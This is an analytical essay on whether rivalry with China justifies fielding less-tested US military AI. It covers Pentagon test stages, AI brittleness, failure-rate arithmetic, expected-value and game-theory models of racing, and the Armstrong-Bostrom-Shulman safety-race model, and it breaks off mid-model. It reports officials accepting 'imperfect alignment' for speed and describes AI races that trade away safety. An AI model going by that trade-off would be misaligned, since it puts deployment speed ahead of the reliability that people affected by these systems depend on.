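# The argument that competition with China justifies fielding less-tested military AI

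## What testing a military AI system involves

Some officials and analysts in the United States argue that the country must field military AI with less testing than it has usually required of new weapons. They say China will field such systems quickly and test them lightly, and that a military that waits for full test results will fall behind. Critics reply that outsiders know little about how China's People's Liberation Army tests its AI. They add that both sides become less safe if both test less thoroughly, and that a capable rival is a reason to test more. The systems in dispute range from software that sorts surveillance pictures or drafts plans for air strikes to drones that can pick and attack a target without further orders.

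The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, starts testing AI systems when they are early designs and continues after they are fielded, meaning given to units for real use rather than trials. The aim is assurance, which is evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

### One drone, from laboratory to service

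A drone might carry a camera and a program that picks out enemy vehicles in the picture. Its developers train the program by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on many thousands of images.

Developmental testing shows whether the drone meets its technical specification. Engineers give the program images it wasn't trained on, count the tanks it misses and the tractors it reports as tanks, then install it on the aircraft and fly it. They may discover that the program loses accuracy once they compress it to fit the drone's small computer, or that the training set has hardly any pictures of snow. Collecting and labelling data takes time, as does retraining a program that falls short and repeating the tests. Rushing this work can cost more in the end. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says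 errors cost least to fix early in development.

Operational testing puts the drone in the hands of ordinary users, in conditions as close to combat as testers can manage, to find out whether it works in its mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the procedures for AI. Testers must hold back a set of data that the developers never see, so that the developers can't tune the program to pass the test. This set shares no images with the training data, and some of its scenes are unlike anything in that data. Testers also check whether operators can predict what the program will do and whether they notice when it goes wrong. The manual mainly covers programs that learn from labelled examples, like the one on this drone. It leaves out generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until test procedures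 for them mature.

Operational testing needs trained crews, test ranges and people to play the enemy, and it has traditionally waited for developmental testing to finish. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the Air Force has handled aircraft. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, a system that fails developmental testing returns to its designers, and full capability can come several years after the first unit can use the system. The report says that this sequence served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but fails for AI, whose developers have to test and retrain in cycles. A programme can therefore save time by merging the stages, at least in principle without losing evidence.

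Security testing looks for ways into the drone's software, data and radio links. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires the security part of operational testing to include representative users and a realistic environment, which may include network defenders, maintainers and the help desk. For AI, testers must also try counter-AI techniques, which are deliberate attempts to deceive or corrupt the program. This testing requires specialists and a working copy of the whole system, and some of it may have to be repeated when the software changes. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department had recently added a manual on developmental security testing.

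The drone may need special approval if no operator has to act between the program finding a vehicle and the drone attacking it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) required rigorous, realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most of them also needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive those reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver clause did not cover testing.

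An unarmed scouting drone thus fell outside the directive. An armed drone whose operator chose each target had to pass the tests but did not need the senior reviews, while a drone that could choose targets without the operator generally needed both. The department has since ordered a rewrite amid an argument over definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update. Approval can be slow even apart from testing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the department's approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy.

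Monitoring begins once units have the drone. Testers watch for drift, a gradual change in the data that reaches the program, and they support plans to restore an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Monitoring can reveal problems that testing on a range could not, because the drone is now operating in real terrain and against real opponents. It need not delay fielding, but it has no end date, and it depends on units recording the camera footage and sending it home. The National Academies committee pointed out that many forward units will lack the bandwidth to send it.

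### Why AI is harder to test than a gun

Testers can describe a howitzer by a few limits: minimum and maximum range, precision, and rate of fire. Within those limits its behaviour changes smoothly, so they can fire it at a handful of ranges and calculate the rest. Where behaviour changes abruptly, as with shells and aircraft near the speed of sound, testers can use physics to predict where the change will occur.

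According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a very small change in the input to a program that learns from data can produce a sharply different output, and the points of failure may be scattered through the range of normal use instead of at its edges. Usually no theory predicts where they are. Standard test designs assume that behaviour between two tested points resembles behaviour at those points, so they make the system look more predictable than it is and miss its worst errors. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and having testers search for the worst cases by using the result of each trial to choose the next.

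Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use, is a common source of trouble. In a 2021 Air Force experiment, developers gave a target-recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that performance fell sharply when the program had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's confidence was about 90%, but its actual success rate was closer to 25%. The false confidence may matter more to users than the errors, because an operator would have seen nothing on the screen to prompt a second look.

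That program was experimental and is now old, but Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed a similar pattern in Maven, the department's target-finding software. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do better, but the gap between the overall and bad-weather figures still shows why a single accuracy score is of limited use to a commander.

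Testing is also difficult because there are so many possible situations. Suppose the drone must recognise eight kinds of vehicle in five sorts of weather, at four times of day, over six types of terrain and from five viewing angles. That makes 4,800 combinations, before anyone adds camouflage, smoke, damaged vehicles or a dirty lens. Testers can use a sample, for instance one in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once, but sampling assumes that the drone will perform similarly in similar situations, and this assumption does not hold for learned programs.

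Developers may retrain the program every few weeks, and test results for one version do not automatically apply to the next. Even two training runs on the same data can produce programs that behave differently.

Results also depend on the operator. An operator who trusts the program too much will accept its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little will reject its correct answers, so software that performs well in the laboratory can perform badly in the field. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

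### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the drone's program gets through a series of trials without a single failure. How good must it be?

Let p be the true chance of failure on each trial, and let the trials be independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A program with a high p could still produce a clean run by luck, and the usual convention is to rule out any p for which that luck would come up less than 5% of the time. The largest p left standing is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

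(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't establish that, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Thirty clean trials give a bound of only about 10%, and lowering it to about 0.1% takes 3,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how the system is used. At that rate, a fleet of drones that examines 10,000 objects in a week could get 100 of them wrong.

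The arithmetic also overstates what the tests show, because real trials rarely meet its conditions. Three hundred frames from one flight over one field are closer to a single trial than to 300. The bound covers only conditions like those in the test, so 300 successes in the Nevada desert in June are almost no evidence of how the system would perform in a Baltic forest in January. Strictly, testing has to start again after a program is retrained, unless its developers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Simulation helps, since a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, but the results are only as good as the simulation's match to the real world.

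### Four meanings of "less tested"

An official who proposes less testing may mean fewer trials. By the calculation above, going from 300 trials without a failure to 30 raises the failure rate that the evidence cannot rule out from about 1% to about 10%. That loss is easy to see, and a commander in a hurry might reasonably accept it.

Making trials less realistic is harder to spot than running fewer of them. The score may improve, because good weather, cooperative targets and expert operators all raise it. The Air Force's missile-finding program would have looked ready for service if its testers had used only the original viewing angle.

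Trials can also become less independent, with the developer choosing the data, running the test and reporting the result. The 2024 manual provides for withheld data to prevent this. But independence can also make testing harder. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) attributes the inadequacy of many research methods for defence programmes to the organisational separation between those who build AI systems and the government bodies that buy them. An outside tester may never see the training data or the inner workings of the program. The manual addresses this with contracts that give independent testers access to both.

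Finally, units may receive a system while testing continues. The Pentagon's new plan for autonomous weapons tends toward this approach. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter in which Pentagon leaders wrote that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems they expand and which they cut. Field use can produce more evidence than any test range, and more realistic evidence. But the first users bear the consequences of failures, and combat is poorly recorded, with often nobody able to go back and establish what a drone overlooked.

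Testing a system after fielding it amounts to a cut in testing only when it replaces trials that would otherwise have come before. A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts treated testing as a continual process in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), and wanted test data from conditions as close as possible to real use. Some savings do not reduce the evidence that testing produces. For example, a crash of an uncrewed aircraft does not kill a pilot, so CNAS suggests that safety rules written for crewed aircraft could change to make uncrewed test flights more efficient.

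### Software that advises and weapons that choose

How much test evidence a system needs depends on what happens when it fails. In a recent Air Force trial, software drafted battle plans for human planners. Its errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one such error, a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. A competent planner who catches the mistake loses a few minutes. If a weapon that selects its own targets makes a similar mistake, no one can catch it before the weapon strikes. That is a reason to accept a failure rate in the planning tool that would be unacceptable in the weapon, and perhaps to field the tool sooner. Ukrainian drone makers draw a similar line, though they are under more pressure to hurry than most. Every company interviewed for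 the Air Force Times article leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

The distinction between recommending targets and attacking them depends on how well a person checks each recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, with Maven in use. Critics claimed that over-reliance on AI had led to targeting errors and civilian deaths. Their claim has not been established, but the pace alone makes it fair to ask how closely anyone could examine each recommendation. Directive 3000.09 did not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets needed no senior review under it, however many strikes followed from its recommendations.

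## The case for fielding sooner because China will

Advocates of fielding military AI sooner argue that waiting is itself dangerous, because if war starts before a drone has finished its trials, troops will have to fight without it. They also expect China to field its systems as soon as they are usable. If so, an American delay for testing would give the People's Liberation Army time to train with AI, build plans around it and perhaps use it in combat first.

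### What officials have argued

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the fullest version of this argument in the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He called military AI a race that would last for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He wrote that the department should treat the time between updates and how quickly units adopt new systems as decisive, and must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

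AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, so his sentence could cover anything from a chatbot that gives slanted answers to a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle.

Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and he listed testing among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX the same month that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". On this view, a late test report is the same kind of risk as a shortage of shells, since either can leave a unit without something it needs in battle.

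The memorandum does not mention China, and it assumes the United States is ahead. Hegseth wrote that the military "must build on its lead over our adversaries", and the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises to "extend" that lead. A country that is ahead may still have reason to hurry, because leads shrink. But it also has some time to spare, and Hegseth did not estimate how large the lead was or how much of it testing would use up.

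In June, President Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors had been employing military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while earlier administrations slowed American adoption with bureaucracy. He named no country and gave no examples. His claim also concerns oversight rather than testing. A military could test a weapon for years and then let it attack without supervision, so even if Trump is right, it doesn't follow that competitors test lightly.

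He still required testing, as part of assurance, one of the memorandum's four pillars. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries use and govern it, which suggests that the government wanted to know more about the practices he had just described. Agencies may hold evidence that they cannot publish. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum leaves out the claim about competitors and mostly lists the memorandum's provisions and the administration's record on AI.

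Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of "what's possible by the adversary", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. An operator could hardly approve each shot in that time, which is a good argument for autonomy but not for lighter testing.

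Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged the risks of AI on 23 September but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reports. He spoke hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States. Calls to slow the development of more capable AI had grown louder after an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Stanley was rejecting those calls rather than discussing weapons testing. He also said that the American technology sector "is ahead" and would stay ahead.

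The Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that a recently departed senior official had already used the word "disarmament" to describe giving up Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software and that the National Security Agency was already trying out. The word suits a tool that is known to work. A commander who waits a year for an unproven targeting program loses whatever it would have contributed, but nobody knows how much that is before the program is tested.

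### Advocates before and outside the Trump administration

The worry about delay predates Hegseth's strategy. In his 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". He tied speed to safety and trustworthiness in the same sentence. Trump's June memorandum replaced Biden's.

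Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, makes this argument in *Deterrence by Design* (2025), the transcript of a Reagan National Defense Forum panel on AI and China. He says he is confident of winning a war in his region but worried about the losses in people, equipment, money and time. He wants to reduce those losses by using AI to blind the enemy's sensors and speed up decisions. He says troops will take more physical risk than their commander is comfortable with and less legal risk, and he proposes taking "a little bit more legal risk to reduce our physical risk". He adds that anyone who moves fast must be ready for something bad to happen and accept responsibility for it.

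This argument is hard to answer because people also die when a system that would have saved them is delayed. Nobody investigates those deaths, though there may be an inquiry when a fielded system kills the wrong people. Paparo also said that people should keep control of offensive operations and that machines should do more of the work in defence, a limit that some others who make this argument leave out.

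Horacio Rozanski, who runs the contractor Booz Allen, said on the same panel that the Chinese were "more reckless than we are". Ten months earlier, in the Fox News opinion piece *AI can't wait*, Rozanski (2025) had argued that China moves faster because the state backs its investors, its companies build on stolen American technology, and it has "far less governance" of AI development. He wanted the United States to do in two years what would take a decade under its current processes.

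Rozanski's company, Booz Allen, has a stake in how quickly the military fields AI. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) called it the leading provider of AI services to the federal government. The panel also included the chief executive of C3 AI, whose software schedules work for a submarine builder, and Joe Lonsdale, who invests in companies that sell ships to the government. Onebrief, which sells military software, endorses the Pentagon's slogan in *In Modern Conflict, Speed Wins. AI Will Help America Win That Race*. Suppliers profit from faster approvals, but they also see firsthand where approvals get stuck.

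People other than suppliers also make the case. In *AI can sharpen America's edge in the Pacific*, Stewart (2025), a former member of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that China "isn't going to wait around for us" and that a conflict in the South China Sea was close. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a more detailed reason to start early. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who is now a research scholar at GovAI, expects a major war to remove most of the obstacles that slow military AI in peacetime, but possibly too late, because factories cannot quickly replace Chinese drone parts and units need time to change their doctrine, training and supply lines. He still wants the Pentagon to keep and modernise its testing, and to invest more in test environments and in red-teaming, where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

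### Five premises and the evidence for them

Put together, these statements make an argument with five premises:

1. China will field military AI sooner than the United States will if it keeps to its usual testing.
2. China will do so partly by testing less.
3. Fielding later than China is costly.
4. Testing causes a significant part of the American delay.
5. The delay costs more than the failures that testing would have prevented.

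Neither the January memorandum nor NSPM-11 contains evidence about when China will field military AI. The evidence elsewhere is more about China's ambition and capability than about dates. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites the American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026, which called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and gave 2030 as its target for overtaking the United States. The article also cites estimates that openly available Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. Michael told the Senate that the American lead was six to 12 months. If either estimate is right, China is slightly behind but could still field sooner if its forces adopt models faster. A vice president at a security company makes that point in the article. Another interviewee warns that China has models outsiders cannot see,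 so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

The argument assumes that China will test its military AI less. The officials and executives who come closest to saying this give no evidence for it, and most of them are not talking about testing. Paparo's remark that potential adversaries "have no guardrails" was about limits on using AI tools. Michael's remark that the adversary "has no rules on this" followed a discussion of AI agents in cyberattacks. Rozanski's "far less governance" could include less testing, but he gave no example of a Chinese system that skipped a trial.

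China could also field sooner without testing less. Michael told the Reagan forum that Beijing can dictate a national priority from the top and connect its data sets faster than the United States can. If those are the reasons for its speed, American forces that cut tests would be compensating for a Chinese advantage unrelated to testing. That might still be sensible, because fielding late is a disadvantage whatever the cause. But advocates could no longer justify the cuts as matching China's lower standards, and they would have to show that reducing testing is the least harmful way to save time.

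**Fielding later is a disadvantage.** There is evidence that AI changes what a force can do. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the Maven targeting software could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. He also points out that the bombing of Iran has not readily produced a favourable strategic outcome. Neither point settles how much a military loses by getting such a system a year after a rival. Hegseth's memorandum treats the loss as obvious. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) dispute that in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, arguing that how widely a military adopts a technology matters more than who fields the most advanced version first.

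**Testing causes much of the delay.** Hegseth listed testing as a blocker but did not estimate how much time it takes. Independent writers generally agree that the Pentagon is slow and attribute this to many causes. Steckler names eight kinds of barrier: testing, technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, integration and oversight. He cites a RAND report in which testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. Its share of development time may be quite different.

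Other accounts attribute slow adoption to procurement and organisation. Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, blame bureaucracy, acquisition processes and organisational culture. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* blames the normal administrative and budget process. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* contrasts Ukrainian volunteers, who can field useful military AI in weeks, with much of the Pentagon, which struggles with far more time and money. Its explanation involves six inputs that a programme must bring together.

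Recent American attempts to field weapons faster have had mixed results. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. American procurement can evidently move fast, although SpektreWorks was copying an Iranian design that had already been used heavily. However, Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though a new board could waive any requirement not set by law, including those on testing. They do not say why it missed the deadline, but they agree with Hegseth that removing many of these barriers was long overdue.

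Some of the delay from testing may come from a shortage of testing capacity. Jack Shanahan, who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI. If programmes are queuing for test ranges and specialists, adding more of both would shorten the wait without reducing the evidence from testing.

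The argument depends on the premise that delay does more harm than failure, which is also its least supported premise. Hegseth stated it as something the department must accept and offered no figures. Paparo's point about casualties is a serious reason to think that delay can do more harm in a war. It is weaker in peacetime, when a flawed system can still cause accidents but there is no battle for a good one to help win. Failures may also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and will work around it.

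### A five-year example

An example with invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on. Suppose the chance of war is 2% in each of the next five years. If war comes, a working AI system prevents 100 units of loss, where a unit is some fixed mixture of lives, equipment and ground. An untested system works with probability 0.6. Testing takes a year, and repairing the faults it uncovers raises that probability to 0.9. Assume for now that a system that fails in war leaves the force no worse off than having no system.

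The expected benefit in any year is the chance of war, times 100, times the probability that the system works. A military that fields the system without ever testing it gets 0.02 × 100 × 0.6 = 1.2 units a year, or 6.0 over five years. One that tests first gets nothing in the first year and 0.02 × 100 × 0.9 = 1.8 in each of the other four, for a total of 7.2. One that fields at once and tests in parallel gets 1.2 in the first year and 7.2 over the next four, for a total of 8.4.

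So testing first beats not testing at all, even though it leaves the force without the system for a fifth of the period. This result depends on the probability p that the untested system works. Fielding it untested averts 10 × p units over five years, which exceeds the 7.2 units averted by testing first only when p is above 0.72. An advocate of untested fielding therefore has to believe that the system is already fairly reliable, and without tests there is little evidence for that belief.

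Parallel testing does best because it gives some protection in the first year and full reliability later. But these totals leave out accidents, and a fielded system can crash, hit friendly forces or mistake a civilian ship for a warship even in peacetime. Parallel testing's advantage over testing first is the 1.2 units it gains in the first year, so testing first is better if the expected harm from accidents that year is above 1.2 units. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that does 12 units of harm would cancel the advantage.

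A higher risk of war does not necessarily favour haste. The table gives expected units of loss averted over five years, before accident costs.

| Risk of war | Fielded untested | Tested first | Fielded at once, tested in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 4% every year | 12.0 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| 1% in the first year, 3% a year after | 7.8 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| 4% in the first year, 2% a year after | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
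| 10% in the first year, 2% a year after | 10.8 | 7.2 | 13.2 |

Doubling the risk in every year doubles all three totals and leaves their order unchanged, but it makes early fielding easier to justify if the harm from accidents stays the same, since the first-year benefit rises from 1.2 to 2.4. Urgency puts untested fielding ahead of testing first only when the first-year risk is more than half the combined risk of the other four years. If the risk in each later year is 2%, the two options are level at a first-year risk of 4%, and untested fielding is well ahead at 10%.

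Stewart's claim that conflict is close therefore matters more to the argument than the claim that China is a formidable rival. The case for skipping tests is no stronger if Chinese AI makes war more damaging or more likely in all five years alike, but it does get stronger if China's early fielding makes the coming year unusually dangerous. Even then, parallel testing beats fielding without tests by at least 2.4 units in every row of the table, so urgency can justify giving troops a system before the tests are finished, but not cancelling the tests.

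Advocates can reply more strongly that AI goes out of date quickly. If the system were useful for only three years, fielding it untested and testing it first would each yield 3.6 units. Over two years, fielding it untested would yield 2.4 units, compared with 1.8 for testing first. A year of tests makes little sense for a model that its supplier will replace in six months. Faster tests would strengthen the case for testing first. Over the original five years, a three-month test before fielding would yield 8.55 units if it found the same faults, slightly more than fielding at once with a year-long test in parallel.

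The example is too simple in ways that favour each side. It leaves out the value of fielded systems in deterring an attack and what units learn by using them, both of which would strengthen the case for fielding early. It also leaves out the harm a system can do when it fails in war. If such a failure adds 50 units of loss, untested fielding yields 4.0 units, testing first 6.8 and parallel testing 7.6. First-year accidents then need to cause only 0.8 units of loss to wipe out the gain from fielding early. If failure adds 150 units, an untested system does as much harm as good on average, so fielding it in the first year gains nothing even before counting accidents. Planning software is unlikely to do nearly that much harm while a competent officer checks its output, but a weapon that fires on its own side's aircraft might.

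## The case that both sides end up less safe

The five-year example took China's behaviour as fixed. Critics of faster fielding object that China also watches the United States and responds. If each government tests less because it expects the other to, both could end up with unreliable weapons and no lead over the other.

### A competition that is not an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the department's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that there was no arms race in military AI, but that believing in one could still do damage. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rival states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth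 at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%.

Scharre thought military AI came nowhere near meeting Wallace's test. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. That figure is a share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. But even if AI spending had doubled that year, it would have added less than one percentage point to the budget's growth.

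Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Making a rival feel less safe can be useful because it may deter an attack, but the rival's response can leave both states worse off.

Suppose the United States shortens its trials and fields a drone a year early. Chinese planners can see that the drone is in service but not how reliable it is, so they hurry their own. American officials then point to the Chinese drone as a reason to shorten the next set of trials. After a few rounds, both militaries get drones sooner, but the drones are less reliable and neither side has gained on the other. Scharre called this a race to the bottom on safety. A mistaken belief that the other side is rushing is enough to start it, so he advised governments to avoid talking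 about an "AI arms race".

His main example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four Ospreys crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. The programme had planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. The same condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Osprey shows that a military will skip tests even when its own people bear the risk, but not that foreign competition makes it do so, because the pressure came from a funding deadline.

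Slow procurement does not ensure thorough testing, since a programme can waste years on paperwork and still rush its trials. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

Scharre agrees with the advocates of speed that America's rivals are less cautious. He wrote that Russia and China were "undoubtedly" less concerned about ethics, safety and international law than the United States, though he gave no evidence of how either tests its weapons. He also quoted the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, as expecting both countries to field AI after less rigorous testing. Scharre and the commission still recommended that the Pentagon improve its testing, so the belief that China tests less rigorously does not by itself justify the United States doing the same.

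### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of a race has already changed how people judge the risks of military AI. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Their historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He did so during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that rivalry is no excuse for going without such limits.

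They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using the supposed race with China to justify tolerating more risk, and say elected and regulatory bodies should decide how much risk to tolerate. They expect tolerating more risk to weaken the United States, because unreliable systems cause mistakes in war and give opponents flaws to exploit.

The comparison with Starr is imperfect. His limit was for power stations, and a city can usually wait for a safe one, while a military may be attacked before its drone is ready. Officials also set the terms, along with industry. Hegseth was making a policy decision as a cabinet member when he accepted "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. But he gave no threshold that testers could measure a system against. If an official said that a 5% failure rate was acceptable in a scouting drone, others could examine that claim, and testers could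 check whether the drone met it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues more broadly against dropping safety rules to win an AI race. He identifies three assumptions behind the idea: that a lead will last, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that going faster makes a country more secure. He challenges the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

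He writes about regulating AI in general, and not all of his argument applies to weapons. For example, the companies he cites as finding good rules helpful do not have to wait for a missile range to test their products. One point that does apply is that the benefit of skipping a test soon disappears if a rival catches up within months, but any fault the test would have found is still in the weapon.

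### When the rival's testing matters

Whether two countries both get stuck cutting corners on testing depends on what each gains by it. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to test a new system fully or skip the tests, without seeing what the other does. The table gives invented scores for how well each country does, with the American score first. Higher is better.

| | China tests | China skips |
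|---|---|---|
| **United States tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China tests its military AI, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by skipping testing and 3 by testing. If China skips testing, the United States gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. The United States does better by skipping whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and get 2, when both could have had 3 by testing.

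These numbers leave out accidents. If crashes, friendly fire and weapons that fail when needed reduce by c the payoff to whichever side skips testing, then skipping yields 4 − c against a rival that tests and 2 − c against one that skips, while testing still yields 3 and 1. Once c is above 1, testing is the better choice whatever China does. With c at 1.5, for instance, skipping yields 2.5 and 0.5.

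In the prisoner's dilemma, an American official does not need to know how China tests, but does need a good estimate of c, the harm from accidents. The official should skip tests if c is low and run them if c is high, whether China is scrupulous or reckless.

Now suppose that a head start is worth less than having reliable weapons on both sides, perhaps because untested weapons make an accidental war more likely.

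| | China tests | China skips |
|---|---|---|
| **United States tests** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States skips** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may settle for a hare if they doubt each other. Each country does best by matching the other's choice to test or skip testing. If China tests with probability q, testing gives the United States an average payoff of 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, while skipping gives it 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Testing is better only when q is above one half.

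In this case, the United States should test only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to test too, and a mistaken belief can be self-fulfilling. If each government thinks the other is only 40% likely to test, both skip testing and each finds its suspicion confirmed. The 50% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. Subtracting c from the payoff of whoever skips testing, to account for accidents, lowers the threshold to (1 − c)/2. If c is 0.4, the threshold is 30%, so the United States should test even if it thinks China is only 31% likely to.

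Advocates who say the United States must test less because China tests lightly are describing a stag hunt. Those who think a head start is worth having whatever China does are describing a prisoner's dilemma, and their argument doesn't depend on how China tests. Officials often use both arguments together, but evidence that China tests carefully would rebut only the first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use similar tables for a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for racing while the rival holds back until it equals the payoff for mutual restraint, because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those payoffs, racing is still better than restraint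 if the rival races, and just as good if the rival holds back. The situation becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can thus depend on a small change in one payoff that nobody has measured.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In both tables, a side either tests fully or not at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let competitors choose how much safety to give up. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so caution slows a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

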